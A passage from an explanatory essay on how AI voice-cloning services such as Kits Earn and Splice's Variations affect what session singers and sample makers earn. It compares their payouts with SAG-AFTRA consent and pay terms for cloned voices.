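That is possible, because many Kits users are probably amateurs who would never have paid $200 for a singer. But the loss would affect session singers more than stars, because Kits AI recommends its instant clones for demos and backing vocals, which are ordinary work for session singers. A singer also can't protect herself by staying out of Kits Earn, since a producer can use somebody else's voice. Joining may therefore make sense for each singer even if the service reduces what singers earn overall.

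Sample makers face a smaller risk from Variations, because the software needs their recordings and Splice pays them when it is used. Voice conversion makes this more complicated for singers, because a producer can license a sung phrase from Splice and convert it to a Kits Earn voice. The sample's maker and the second singer each receive a small payment, but the producer no longer needs to hire anyone to sing the phrase again.

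Union terms protect session singers more when a record label clones their voices than Kits Earn does. Under the rules in SAG-AFTRA's *Contract Bulletin* (2025), the label generally needs the singer's written consent for each project, separate from the recording contract and reasonably specific about the use. If a released track uses the clone, the singer receives at least the minimum pay for three "sides" (the union counts roughly one song as a side). An independent producer who downloads a Kits Earn voice normally has no contract with the union, and the singer receives 20 cents a minute.
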